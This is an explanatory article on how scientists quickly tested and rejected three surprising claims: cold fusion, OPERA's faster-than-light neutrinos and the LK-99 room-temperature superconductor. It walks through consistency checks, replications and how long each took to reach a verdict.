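# Rapid community verification of surprising scientific claims, from cold fusion to LK-99

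## Three claims and how quickly each was settled

Fast verification is independent testing that brings most specialists to a shared judgement on a new scientific claim within weeks or months. It is rare. Scientists build on some published results and ignore the rest, and errors come to light over years, if at all. The claims that are verified quickly tend to be surprising ones, meaning results that most specialists thought very unlikely before they saw the evidence.

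In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann, of the University of Southampton, and Stanley Pons, of the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small cell at room temperature. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under a mountain in Italy, reported neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. In July 2023 a team at a start-up in Seoul claimed that LK-99, a grey, lead-based material, conducted electricity without resistance at temperatures above the boiling point of water.

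None of the three claims held up. Testing them still counts as verification, because verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true. The same experiments in the same laboratories would have confirmed LK-99 if it had been a room-temperature superconductor.

### Fusion in a small cell

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. It powers the Sun and releases far more energy per gram than any chemical reaction. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when something brings them extremely close together. In the Sun and in experimental reactors, temperatures of millions of degrees do this.

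The fuel in the 1989 experiment was deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus holds a neutron as well as a proton. (Heavy water is water made with deuterium.) When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce helium-3 and a free neutron. The rest of the time they almost always produce a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A third outcome, helium-4 with a burst of gamma radiation, is about a million times rarer. If fusion was producing heat in the experiment, it should therefore also have produced neutrons and tritium in proportion to that heat.

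Fleischmann and Pons put a palladium rod in heavy water, wound a platinum wire around it and ran a current between the two. Palladium readily absorbs hydrogen, and the current drove deuterium into the metal. They measured the heat from the cell, a technique called calorimetry, and reported excess heat, meaning that more energy left the cell as heat than they had put in. According to *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (Levi, 1989), a report in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) magazine *Physics Today*, the pair said that fusion was producing heat at four times the input power, with more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for longer than 120 hours. One morning they had found the rod melted and part of the apparatus destroyed. Cheves Walling, a colleague at Utah, argued that chemistry could not account for the heat, since burning all the hydrogen the palladium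 could hold would release less than they had measured.

Nuclear physics could not account for the heat either. In a molecule of deuterium gas the two nuclei are 0.74 angstroms apart (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), and at that distance they practically never fuse. Inside palladium they are more than twice as far apart, even where several share one gap in the metal. The Utah team also estimated that the cell gave off neutrons and tritium at only about a billionth of the rate expected if fusion were producing the heat. To accept the claim, a physicist had to believe both that palladium made nuclei fuse in some unknown way and that this fusion produced almost none of the usual particles.

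At about the same time, a second group, led by Steven Jones at Brigham Young University, reported a small number of neutrons from a similar cell, but no heat. The fusion rate they inferred was about 14 orders of magnitude lower than Fleischmann and Pons's heat required. People called both results "cold fusion", which made it harder to tell what a given experiment had refuted.

### Neutrinos that arrived early

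Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them through the Earth's crust to the Gran Sasso Laboratory in central Italy, about 730 km away. The OPERA detector there was designed to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another. Its physicists realised that they could also measure the neutrinos' time of flight, the time they took to make the trip, and use it to calculate their speed.

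Light would need about 2.4 milliseconds for the trip. From more than 15,000 neutrino events, the collaboration calculated that the neutrinos were taking about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) less. That is a lead of some 18 metres over the whole distance. As a fraction of the speed of light, *c*, the excess comes to

(*v* − *c*)/*c* ≈ 60 nanoseconds ÷ 2.4 milliseconds ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or 25 parts in a million. According to CERN's announcement, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), the team knew the distance to within 20 centimetres and the flight time to within 10 nanoseconds. If those figures were right, 60 nanoseconds was far too much to put down to chance.

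In Einstein's special relativity, nothing with mass can reach the speed of light in a vacuum, *c*, because getting closer to it takes ever more energy, without limit. A signal that travelled faster than light would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent. Neutrinos have a little mass, so they should travel slightly slower than light. As a fraction of *c*, the shortfall is about half the square of the ratio of a neutrino's rest energy to its total energy. A generous rest energy of 2 electronvolts and the beam's average energy of 17 billion electronvolts give about 7 × 10⁻²¹. The collaboration's own paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), put the upper limit at 10⁻¹⁹ and stated that any larger difference from *c* would mean that relativity fails for neutrinos. The difference OPERA first reported was more than a hundred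 trillion times larger than that limit.

OPERA reported a measurement that its members could not explain, which is a weaker kind of claim than the ones from Utah and Seoul. The collaboration did not announce that relativity had failed. Antonio Ereditato, its spokesperson, said that months of checks had found no instrumental fault, declined to interpret the result and asked other groups to measure it for themselves.

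### A superconductor hotter than boiling water

In an ordinary wire, electrons bounce off atoms and lose energy as heat, which is called electrical resistance. Below a superconductor's critical temperature, electrons form pairs that move through the material without losing energy this way. Aluminium's critical temperature is about one degree above absolute zero.

Physicists look for two signs of superconductivity. One is that electrical resistance falls to zero, which is hard to prove because instruments can only show that it is too small to measure. The other is the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor expels magnetic fields and so can hover over a magnet. Neither sign is enough on its own, because a sharp fall in resistance can have other causes and, as Scientific American noted in its LK-99 article *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical*, plain graphite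 also floats above magnets.

LK-99 is lead apatite, a crystal of lead, phosphorus and oxygen, with copper replacing some of the lead. It is named after the initials of Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, who led the work at the Quantum Energy Research Centre. Two overlapping papers appeared online on 22 July 2023. The second, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), reported a critical temperature above 400 kelvin (127 °C) at ordinary pressure. Its evidence included resistance that the team considered low enough to count as zero, a magnetic response thousands of times stronger than graphite's in one sample, and a video of a pellet tilting up off a magnet with one edge still down. The team conceded that the levitation was "not perfect".

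Lee and Kim claimed superconductivity at 400 kelvin, when the record at ordinary pressure had stood at 133 kelvin since 1993. Other materials superconduct at up to about 260 kelvin, but only under pressures like those in the Earth's outer core. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, put the new ordinary-pressure record at 151 kelvin, still about 250 degrees below Lee and Kim's claim.

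No known law of physics rules out a superconductor at 400 kelvin, so LK-99 was a less radical claim than the other two. Specialists doubted it mostly because the claimed temperature was so much higher than that of known superconductors, and because similar claims had failed before. Copper chloride, sandwiches of aluminium and carbon, and several other materials had all been mistaken for room-temperature superconductors for a while.

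### Replications, null results and verdicts

People following LK-99 online used the word "replication" for many different things. Replication means repeating an experiment with materials and a procedure close enough to the original that the outcome bears on the original claim. Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, did this at India's National Physical Laboratory. They made the same ingredients, baked them at the temperatures in the Korean recipe and put a piece of the product on a magnet, where it sat without levitating. This was a null result, meaning that the experiment looked for the claimed effect and did not find it.

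A null result counts for more when the test is more sensitive, meaning that it had a better chance of showing a real effect or could have shown a smaller one. Cold fusion is the clearest case. By June 1989 many laboratories had looked for neutrons and found none at the level Fleischmann and Pons had reported, which was good evidence against their claim. Many of those experiments, Levi noted, were too insensitive to detect the much fainter signal Jones had reported, so they provided almost no evidence against his claim.

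Null results also leave the first team's observation unexplained. It may be an artefact, which is a signal produced by the apparatus, an impurity or the analysis rather than by the claimed effect. When someone finds the artefact and can switch it on and off, the observation is explained.

A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, in which outside experts vet it for a journal. OPERA and the LK-99 team both released preprints, so any physicist could read the details at once, whereas Fleischmann and Pons announced their claim to the press first. The verdict is the judgement that most specialists settle on and use to decide whether to keep working on the claim. Its date is always an estimate, usually taken from the public statement that best records it.

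### From announcement to verdict

Fleischmann and Pons made their announcement on 23 March 1989. Objections and test results accumulated during April, and many of them came out together from 1 May, day 39, when physicists met in Baltimore. However, groups at Texas A&M and Stanford also reported excess heat that spring. Critics identified several ways to mismeasure the heat, but no single artefact was generally accepted as the explanation. On 8 November, day 230, a US Department of Energy panel issued the negative report used here as the verdict.

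Day 0 for OPERA is 23 September 2011. By 30 September (day 7), Cohen and Glashow (2011) had raised a serious objection in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*: neutrinos that fast should have lost most of their energy on the way to Italy. In October, physicists on ICARUS, another Gran Sasso detector, looked for signs of that loss and found none. OPERA repeated its measurement with shorter beam pulses and got the same early arrival, which CERN reported on 18 November (day 56), but this was not an independent test because the same team used much of the same equipment. On 23 February 2012 (day 153), the collaboration disclosed two possible timing faults, one of them a loose cable. The first independent timing came on 16 March (day 175), when Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* that seven neutrinos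 had travelled at the speed of light, within the errors. On 8 June (day 259), CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, told a conference in Kyoto that all four Gran Sasso experiments, including OPERA, now had results consistent with light speed.

LK-99 was settled much faster. By 27 July, day 5, Harris (2023) had quoted specialists with specific complaints in *Have scientists in Korea discovered the first room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?* Douglas Natelson of Rice University had noticed what looked like the same magnetic data in both papers, on very different scales. The New Delhi null result followed on 31 July, day 9. On 7 and 8 August, two Beijing groups explained the half-levitation and the drop in resistance; a copper sulphide impurity had caused the drop. On 16 August, day 25, *Nature* published Garisto's (2023) *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor*,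 which reported that many specialists were confident the matter was closed.

| | Cold fusion | OPERA neutrinos | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (day 0) | 23 March 1989 | 23 September 2011 | 22 July 2023 |
| First serious objection | by day 39 | day 7 | by day 5 |
| First independent test | by day 39 | October 2011 (energy loss); day 175 (timing) | day 9 |
| Identified cause | none agreed | day 153 | days 16–17 |
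| Verdict | day 230 | day 259 | day 25 |

The figures in the bottom row are the least certain. Dating the cold fusion verdict to the Baltimore meeting would give 39 days instead of 230, and by June Levi was already writing that the euphoria was fading. OPERA's 259 days probably overstate how long physicists were in doubt. On the day of the ICARUS result, Inside Science's *Faster-than-Light Neutrino Results Laid to Rest* (2012) already treated the anomaly as resolved, and much of the remaining wait was for pulsed-beam runs that CERN had scheduled for May. The LK-99 figure may instead be too low. Richard Greene, a superconductivity physicist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American for *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That's Fine* that it was still slightly too early to dismiss the claim for good. In November 2023, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* noted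 that other groups had done most of the experiments hastily in the first few weeks. It reported new experiments and also concluded that LK-99 is not a room-temperature superconductor.

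## Checking a claim against what else would have to be true

The quickest way to test a surprising claim is a consistency check. This means working out what else would have to be true if the claim were true, and seeing whether it is. If somebody has already published measurements of one of these consequences, the check needs no new experiment and can be done in an afternoon, so it often produces the first serious objection to a claim.

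### The missing neutrons

Fleischmann and Pons themselves published how much heat and how many neutrons their cell produced, the two numbers needed for the simplest check on cold fusion.

Nuclear physicists count energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV), and 1 MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Of the two common outcomes of deuterium fusion, the one with a neutron releases about 3.3 MeV and the one with tritium about 4.0 MeV, an average of 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The claimed heat was 10 watts (10 joules a second) from each cubic centimetre of palladium, which would take

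10 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ fusions per second.

If deuterium fusion had produced the reported heat, half of the reactions should have released a neutron, so each cubic centimetre should have emitted roughly 10¹³ neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 10⁴, a billion times too few. Their reported run lasted for days, but an unshielded source of 10¹³ neutrons a second would give a person standing a metre away a fatal dose of radiation in well under an hour.

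Even the figure of 10⁴ neutrons a second was doubtful. Fleischmann and Pons had inferred it from gamma rays, which water emits when it captures neutrons. Gamma rays were a sensible signal to look for. Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues (1990) explained in *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons* that a fusion neutron travels only about 5 centimetres in water between collisions, so a few inches of water around a cell would slow most of them down. But physicists at MIT argued that the published gamma-ray spectrum had the wrong shape. According to the AIP report, Fleischmann and Pons said at a meeting in Los Angeles in early May that they no longer had confidence in these measurements, though they stood by their claim about the heat. Giving up the neutron figure didn't help that claim, because fusion producing that much heat should still have emitted 10¹³ neutrons a second,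 and other laboratories were not finding even 10⁴.

Theorists also calculated how often deuterium nuclei should fuse. Two nuclei that lack the energy to overcome their repulsion can still, very rarely, pass through it by quantum tunnelling. Koonin and Nauenberg (1989), in *Cold fusion in isotopic hydrogen molecules*, put the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ per second for the two nuclei in a deuterium molecule. At that rate, a mass of cold deuterium gas equal to the Sun's would produce about three fusions a year. The heat claimed in Utah would have required about 10⁻¹⁰ fusions per second for each pair of nuclei, more than 50 orders of magnitude faster.

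That gap is a weaker argument against cold fusion than the missing neutrons, though it looks more damning, because the rate of tunnelling depends so steeply on the distance between nuclei. Koonin and Nauenberg's calculated rate was some 10 orders of magnitude above an earlier estimate. If a muon, a particle about 200 times heavier than the electron, takes the electron's place in a deuterium molecular ion, the nuclei sit about 200 times closer together and the rate rises by 80 orders of magnitude. According to the AIP report, the electron would only have to be about 10 times heavier to reach the Utah rate. Nobody could name anything in palladium that would have this effect, but a defender of cold fusion could hope to find it.

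The missing neutrons were harder to explain. The calculation of how many there should be assumes nothing about how the nuclei come together, only that once they do, they break up in the usual proportions. Chemists at Utah therefore proposed that the proportions were different inside the metal. The nuclei would fuse into helium-4, normally the one-in-a-million outcome, and the palladium would absorb the energy that usually leaves as a gamma ray. One speaker in the *Baltimore Cold Fusion Sessions Abstracts*, from the physicists' meeting that May, estimated that this required changing the odds of the reactions by 12 orders of magnitude. It is hard to see how palladium could do this, because a newly fused nucleus breaks up within about 10⁻²¹ seconds, and in that time even light would cover less than a hundredth of the distance to the nearest palladium atom. An MIT theorist wrote a paper suggesting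 a mechanism but later withdrew it.

The helium reply could also be tested. Fusion into helium-4 releases about 24 MeV for each atom formed, so 10 watts would produce about 2.6 × 10¹² helium atoms a second, and a 120-hour run would produce about 10¹⁸ per cubic centimetre of palladium. Walling said that the Utah group had detected helium-4 but did not yet know how much, so nobody could compare the amount with the heat.

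The neutron count thus ruled out ordinary deuterium fusion as the source of the heat, but somebody still had to check the calorimetry to find out whether the heat was real.

### Neutrinos with too much energy left

The theorists Cohen and Glashow based their objection to OPERA's result on an analogy with Cherenkov radiation, the light that a charged particle emits when it travels through water faster than light does in water. The particle loses energy as it emits this light. Neutrinos have no charge, but they are subject to the weak nuclear force. Cohen and Glashow showed that a neutrino moving faster than light in a vacuum should lose energy in a similar way, mostly by emitting an electron and its antiparticle, a positron.

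Conservation of energy and momentum normally forbids this, because a neutrino has far too little mass to produce two heavier particles. A faster-than-light neutrino, however, would have more energy than a light-speed particle with the same momentum, and the surplus acts like extra mass. This effective mass is √δ × *E*, where *E* is the neutrino's energy and

δ = (*v*² − *c*²)/*c*²,

which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at OPERA's speed. For a neutrino of 17.5 GeV (billion electronvolts), close to the beam's average, it comes to about 120 MeV. An electron and a positron together need only 1 MeV. Any neutrino above about 140 MeV could emit a pair, and nearly all of OPERA's were far above that.

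Each emission would take about three-quarters of the neutrino's energy on average. Over many neutrinos, the loss per unit of distance is

d*E*/d*x* = −(25/448) × (*G*² / 192π³) × *E*⁶δ³,

where *G*, the Fermi constant, sets the strength of the weak force. Because of the sixth power, doubling a neutrino's energy makes it lose energy 64 times as fast. Adding up the loss over the whole trip gives

1/*E*⁵ = 1/*E*₀⁵ + 1/*E*ₜ⁵,

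where *E*₀ is the energy at the start and *E*ₜ depends only on the speed and the distance. For OPERA's speed and 730 km, *E*ₜ is about 12.5 GeV. A neutrino that left CERN with 40 GeV would arrive with 12.5 GeV, and one that left with 17.5 GeV would arrive with about 12.1. Few if any should reach Italy with more than 12.5 GeV.

OPERA had already published evidence of neutrinos well above this ceiling. To test whether the early arrival depended on energy, the collaboration had split 5,489 of its neutrinos into two groups at 20 GeV. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (Evslin, 2011) recounts that the upper group averaged 42.9 GeV. Cohen and Glashow also pointed to Super-Kamiokande, in Japan, which had recorded neutrinos of 1,000 GeV that had crossed about 10,000 km of the Earth, and to IceCube, at the South Pole, which had recorded neutrinos above 100,000 GeV. For the IceCube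 neutrinos to have kept so much energy, δ must be below 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about three million times smaller than OPERA's value.

The calculation itself needed checking. Huo, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited*, reported that in October nobody they had been in touch with seemed to have reproduced it. They then reproduced it by two methods and showed that the ceiling is not sharp, because a neutrino loses its energy in a few large steps and some neutrinos reach Italy before the first. The chance of arriving without emitting a pair is 79% at 12.5 GeV, 29% at 17.5 GeV and 9% at 20 GeV, so a few neutrinos somewhat above the ceiling would prove little. But at 40 GeV the same formula gives a chance of less than 1 in 10³³.

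### The pairs that ICARUS did not see

The ICARUS detector, with 760 tonnes of liquid argon, sat in the same beam as OPERA, so its physicists could look for both the lost energy and the pairs in data they had already recorded. *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2011) compared the detector's data with simulations of the beam travelling from CERN at light speed and at the speed OPERA reported. Cohen was a co-author. The paper lowered the published loss rate by a fifth, but this raised the ceiling only from 12.5 to about 13 GeV, because the ceiling varies inversely with the fifth root of that rate.

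| Events in ICARUS | Seen | Expected at light speed | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions that turn the neutrino into a charged particle | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| The same, with more than 25 GeV deposited (muon neutrinos) | 25 | 18 | less than 0.000001 |
| Collisions that leave it a neutrino | 89 | 93 | 33 |
| Electron–positron pairs | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

The last figure is so large because a neutrino would not have to hit anything to emit a pair, and about two trillion neutrinos had passed through the detector. Antonello and colleagues found no pairs and concluded with 90% confidence that δ was below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 2,000 times smaller than OPERA's value. If δ had been at that limit, they should still have caught about two pairs.

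This check did not depend on timing neutrinos to the nanosecond, so a fault in OPERA's clocks or cables could not have affected it. ICARUS's own time-of-flight measurement came five months later.

### Neutrinos from an exploding star

Physicists already had a speed measurement over a far longer distance. On 23 February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded 25 neutrinos from supernova 1987A, a star that had exploded about 160,000 light years away. A photograph taken three hours later shows the star's light. If those neutrinos had travelled faster than light by 25 parts in a million, they would have arrived about four years early. According to Evslin, the three-hour gap means they could have exceeded the speed of light by at most 3 parts in a billion.

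The supernova neutrinos had energies of only 7.5 to 40 MeV, however, and OPERA's were about a thousand times more energetic, so both results could hold if only energetic neutrinos outrun light. The supernova data limit this idea too, because all 12 neutrinos in the Japanese detector arrived within 13 seconds of one another. If speed rose with energy, the more energetic ones should have arrived well before the rest over such a distance. Evslin calculated that the excess over light speed would have to grow faster than the 2.6th power of the energy to fit both results. In that case OPERA's 42.9 GeV group should have shown nearly 20 times the excess of its 13.9 GeV group. The two groups showed about the same excess, but the errors were so large that Evslin put the mismatch at only about 1.7 standard deviations.

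The limit also assumes that the neutrinos and the light left the star at about the same time. In *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited*, Brodsky and Gardner (2011) noted that astrophysicists did not understand supernovae well enough to be sure of this. If the neutrinos left years later and happened to catch up just as the light reached Earth, OPERA's speed could still be correct. They called this coincidence very improbable but not impossible.

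### What it took to escape

Theorists proposed many models in which OPERA was right, and each had to get around the energy-loss argument. *On the generality of the Cohen and Glashow constraints* (Villante and Vissani, 2011) showed that this argument needs only three assumptions: energy and momentum are conserved for at least one observer, a neutrino's speed is related to its energy and momentum in the standard way, and the existing speed measurements are correct. Under these assumptions, a neutrino could avoid emitting pairs only if something cancelled its surplus energy. In the paper's example of such a cancellation, neutrinos between 0.1 and 1 GeV travel slower than light by 2.7 parts in a thousand, a difference over a hundred times the size of OPERA's excess. Between 1 and 100 GeV they travel slightly faster than light, and at all other energies they travel exactly at light speed. Villante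 and Vissani thought this implausible.

Brodsky and Gardner described a neater explanation. In their scenario, light travels slightly below the universe's true speed limit because it interacts with some unseen kind of matter. Neutrinos travelling at that limit would outrun light without having any surplus energy to lose. This avoids the pair argument completely, but it requires a new kind of matter that slows light by just the right amount, and it still needs the supernova coincidence.

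Evslin explored a third possibility, that particles exceed the usual speed of light only inside dense matter. OPERA's neutrinos had crossed solid rock, while those from the supernova had crossed nearly empty space. If electrons had the same raised speed limit in rock as neutrinos, neutrinos could not emit pairs there. But physicists had shown that the speed limit for electrons in a near-vacuum matches the usual speed of light to within about one part in 10¹⁵, so the effect would have to vanish quickly as matter thins out. Another objection was that the beam's neutrinos come from decaying particles called pions, and a pion could not give a neutrino more than about 5 GeV if the neutrino were as fast as OPERA reported at the moment of decay. A model of this kind would avoid that objection too, because pions in the CERN beam decay in a near-vacuum, where neutrinos would still behave normally.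 It would require a new field with carefully chosen properties, and some versions would also change fusion in the Sun's core.

These models are exceptions to the argument, but they require many more assumptions than a timing error of 60 nanoseconds, which could also explain OPERA's result.

### The flat bands of LK-99

With LK-99, theory at first pointed the wrong way. Electrons in a crystal can have only certain ranges of energy, called bands. In most bands an electron's energy varies a good deal with its momentum. In a flat band it hardly varies, so electrons move slowly and a great many of them have nearly the same energy. That can favour superconductivity. In a standard approximation the critical temperature is proportional to

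exp(−1/(*U*ρ)),

where *U* is the strength of the attraction that pairs electrons and ρ is the number of electron states available at the energy where pairing happens. A flat band makes ρ very large.

At the end of July 2023, *Origin of correlated isolated flat bands in copper-substituted lead phosphate apatite* (Griffin, 2023) calculated the bands of lead apatite with one copper atom in place of a lead atom, using density functional theory, the standard way to estimate how electrons behave in a solid. Griffin found two very flat, half-filled bands at just the right energy and called them a common signature of superconductors with high critical temperatures.

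Griffin also found that the flat bands appeared only when copper replaced lead on one of the crystal's two kinds of lead site. Copper had 1.08 electronvolts less energy on the other kind, so it should tend to go there instead.

Other theorists soon found further problems. In *Electronic structure of the putative room-temperature superconductor Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023), Si and Held found the same flat bands but concluded that the electrons in them would repel each other too strongly to move, making the undoped material an insulator. In *Electronic Structure and Vibrational Stability of Copper-substituted Lead Apatite (LK-99)* (2023), Cabezas-Escares, Alexandrova and colleagues found that the crystal arrangement with half-filled bands was unstable, meaning that its atoms would not stay in place. In *Comment on "Origin of correlated isolated flat bands"* (2023), Swift and Lyons reproduced Griffin's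 result with a similar method. When they used a more accurate one, the half-filled band split into a full band and an empty one 0.9 electronvolts higher, which would also make the material an insulator. They added that this alone did not rule out superconductivity, since adding or removing electrons could leave a band partly filled.

Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave the most thorough answer in *Pb9Cu(PO4)6(OH)2*, combining experiment with theory. They made LK-99 and got a mixture of substances. They picked out a crystal about half a millimetre long and measured its structure with X-rays. The structure agreed with the X-ray pattern in the Korean papers, so the same compound was probably the main ingredient of the original samples. The crystal was also transparent. A material that lets visible light through has no electrons free to carry a current, so the crystal could not be a superconductor.

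Jiang and colleagues also recalculated the bands. They used published structures of undoped lead apatite and added a copper atom in the model, although Garisto credited their X-ray measurement with making the calculation possible. They found flat bands in all four versions they tried, and explained why these bands would not help superconductivity. A band can be flat because electron waves spread over many atoms and interfere, and such a band can support superconductivity. It can also be flat because each electron is stuck on its own atom. If copper atoms were so far apart that electrons never hopped between them, the band would be perfectly flat and the material would carry no current. LK-99's bands were close to this second kind. Jiang and colleagues estimated that superconductivity would need an attraction between electrons of about 0.1 electronvolts, but they calculated a repulsion of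 around 2 to 3.5 electronvolts. They thought the material was more likely to be a magnet. A year later, *Non-Fermi liquid to charge-transfer Mott insulator in flat bands* (2024) also classed the bands as localised on single atoms.

The early calculations misled people partly because theorists had to guess where the copper was. They were also a weaker test than the neutron check. Ordinary deuterium fusion that produces heat must also produce neutrons, so a lack of neutrons is strong evidence against it. But superconductors don't need flat bands, and many materials with flat bands are insulators or magnets, so finding flat bands in LK-99 was only weak evidence that it was a superconductor.

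### How much a consistency check can settle

Cohen and Glashow wrote that they had refuted the faster-than-light interpretation of OPERA's result. Evslin objected that no theoretical argument can disprove an experiment, and that only another group's failure to repeat it can. Evslin was right that Cohen and Glashow's argument could not locate an error in OPERA's measurement, but it did show that either the measurement or at least one of a short list of well-tested assumptions was wrong. Most physicists readily doubted the measurement, because those assumptions had survived many experiments and OPERA's timing had come from one.

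The choice is much harder when the assumptions are in doubt. Jiang and colleagues allowed for three possibilities with LK-99: the assumed structure was wrong, the calculations were wrong, or both were right and the material was not a superconductor. They had reason to be careful, because their calculations also implied that ordinary lead apatite, without any copper, was unstable. *Rolling stones and structural stability of LK-99* pointed out that chemists had known the structure of lead apatite for some 70 years.

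## Repeating the experiment in other laboratories

Evslin's point was that only a second experiment can overturn a first, but some experiments were easier to repeat than others. Any chemist could order the palladium and heavy water for cold fusion in 1989, and any materials laboratory could order the lead, copper and phosphorus for LK-99 in 2023. Repeating OPERA's measurement required a neutrino beam and a giant detector hundreds of kilometres from the beam's source, and very few physicists had access to both.

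### What the testers had to work from

Fleischmann and Pons published a short paper in April 1989, mostly about heat. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, list what it omitted or left vague: how to prepare the palladium, how the metal took up deuterium over time, the exact shape of the cell, how to calibrate the heat measurements and which control experiments the pair had run. (Some of the three work on cold fusion and think scientists dismissed it too quickly.) The most obvious control is to run the same cell with ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium. Douglas Morrison, a CERN physicist who collected cold fusion results from around the world, writes in *Review of Cold Fusion* (1990) that he heard Fleischmann admit in a lecture on 31 March that they had not tried this. The Utah patent application, which gave more detail, became public about a year after the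 announcement. Fleischmann, Pons and colleagues (1990) submitted their fuller account, *Calorimetry of the palladium-deuterium-heavy water system*, on 21 December 1989, after most of the tests were over.

Other laboratories had to guess at the details of Fleischmann and Pons's experiment. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an article in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science, describes how chemists there began on 24 March with a newspaper story that mentioned palladium, heavy water and electricity. They guessed that the liquid contained perchloric acid, then lithium perchlorate, and were wrong both times. Around the end of the month they got a much-faxed copy of the unpublished paper and learned that it contained lithium deuteroxide, and that thicker palladium gave more heat. Their wire was only a quarter of a millimetre thick, and by then palladium had almost sold out. They worked out how to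 pretreat the metal from papers Fleischmann had written years earlier on a different subject. On 19 April they heard a rumour that the palladium had to be cast, and spent the night melting some in a geologist's furnace. They later found out that Fleischmann and Pons had used ordinary extruded wire. When they built a replica of the Utah cell, they estimated its dimensions from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale.

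People testing LK-99 had a recipe from the first day. It has three steps:

1. Heat lead oxide with lead sulphate at 725 °C for a day to make lanarkite.
2. Heat copper with phosphorus in a vacuum at 550 °C for two days to make copper phosphide.
3. Grind the two products together, seal them in an evacuated quartz tube and heat them at 925 °C for about ten hours.

The recipe for LK-99 was less simple than it looked. In *'Room-temperature superconductor' LK-99 fails replication tests* (Harris, 2023), Ross Colman, who took part in an attempt at Charles University in Prague, complained that details were missing. The Korean team had not given the dimensions of the equipment, explained how the temperature should change during each stage, or mentioned that the mixture melts at 925 °C.

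Even a perfect run would not give a pure product. Thakur, Schulze and Ruck (2023), in *On the synthesis methodologies to prepare 'Pb9Cu(PO4)6O'*, wrote out the balanced reaction. Multiplied up to whole numbers, it is

6 lanarkite + 6 copper phosphide → 1 LK-99 + 6 copper sulphide + 5 copper oxide + 3 lead.

By weight, only a little over half of the product is LK-99.

OPERA's physicists gave by far the most complete account. They published the whole timing chain, from the proton beam at CERN to the detector's electronics, with the delay and uncertainty of each part. Anyone could check it for mistakes on paper, but nobody could build a second OPERA in a few months, since its target sections alone weighed about 1,250 tons.

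### Searching for heat and neutrons

The Caltech effort began with two postdocs and grew to about 20 people, led by the chemist Nathan Lewis and the physicist Charles Barnes. Their neutron detector, designed for studying the fusion reactions inside stars, was 100,000 times more sensitive than the one in Utah. Twelve tubes of helium-3 surrounded the sample inside about a ton of wax, plastic and graphite. Outer sheets of plastic flashed when a cosmic ray passed through, so a computer could discard the false counts. The cell that best matched the Utah description ran for more than 450 hours, although its palladium should have filled with deuterium in about 33. The group measured the heat from identical cells in the chemistry building.

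The group also tried very pure wire, cast palladium and metal supplied by Texas A&M University, where chemists had reported excess heat from cells made with the same material. Each set of cells had its own controls. Lewis's group found no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium, and published the results that August as *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989).

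Harwell, Britain's atomic energy laboratory, had a head start because Fleischmann told David Williams, a friend who worked there, about the discovery on 13 March, ten days before the press conference. Fleischmann also helped with the first experiments. Williams's team included electrochemists, nuclear chemists and physicists. According to Morrison, they spent about half a million dollars and used equipment worth $6 million, including what he considered the best calorimeter in the world. On 7 May, The Sunday Times' *Harwell scientists pour cold water on cold fusion* (1989) reported that the team had found neither heat nor radiation. Harwell announced on 15 June that it was stopping. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Cold fusion Harwell*, government minister Michael Spicer said this was because a comprehensive set of experiments had shown no evidence of fusion.

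Fleischmann and Pons also helped General Electric with experiments whose results the company kept secret. General Electric ran a large series of its own as well, and its staff told Morrison that these cells produced no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays.

Moshe Gai of Yale and Kelvin Lynn of Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for the much fainter neutron signal that Jones had reported. They copied the Brigham Young set-up as closely as they could, ran cells for up to two weeks and discarded every count that coincided with a cosmic ray, which left a background of only 1.4 counts an hour. In *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989), they reported that any neutron emission was at least 50 times weaker than Jones had claimed and about a million times weaker than Fleischmann and Pons had. Jones then accepted an invitation to run a joint experiment in Gai's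 laboratory, and in October the two reported no neutron bursts beyond those that cosmic rays could explain.

Michael Salamon's group at the University of Utah tested Pons's own cells instead of building copies. With his agreement, they put neutron and gamma-ray detectors under a table in his laboratory and monitored four cells running on top of it for five weeks in May and June 1989. They found no sign of fusion, and Morrison gives their upper limit on fusion power as a trillionth of a watt. Pons later said that a cell had released excess heat for two hours during a power cut, when the detectors were off. But neutrons would have made the sodium in one detector radioactive, with a half-life of 15 hours, so a strong burst should still have been detectable when the power came back.

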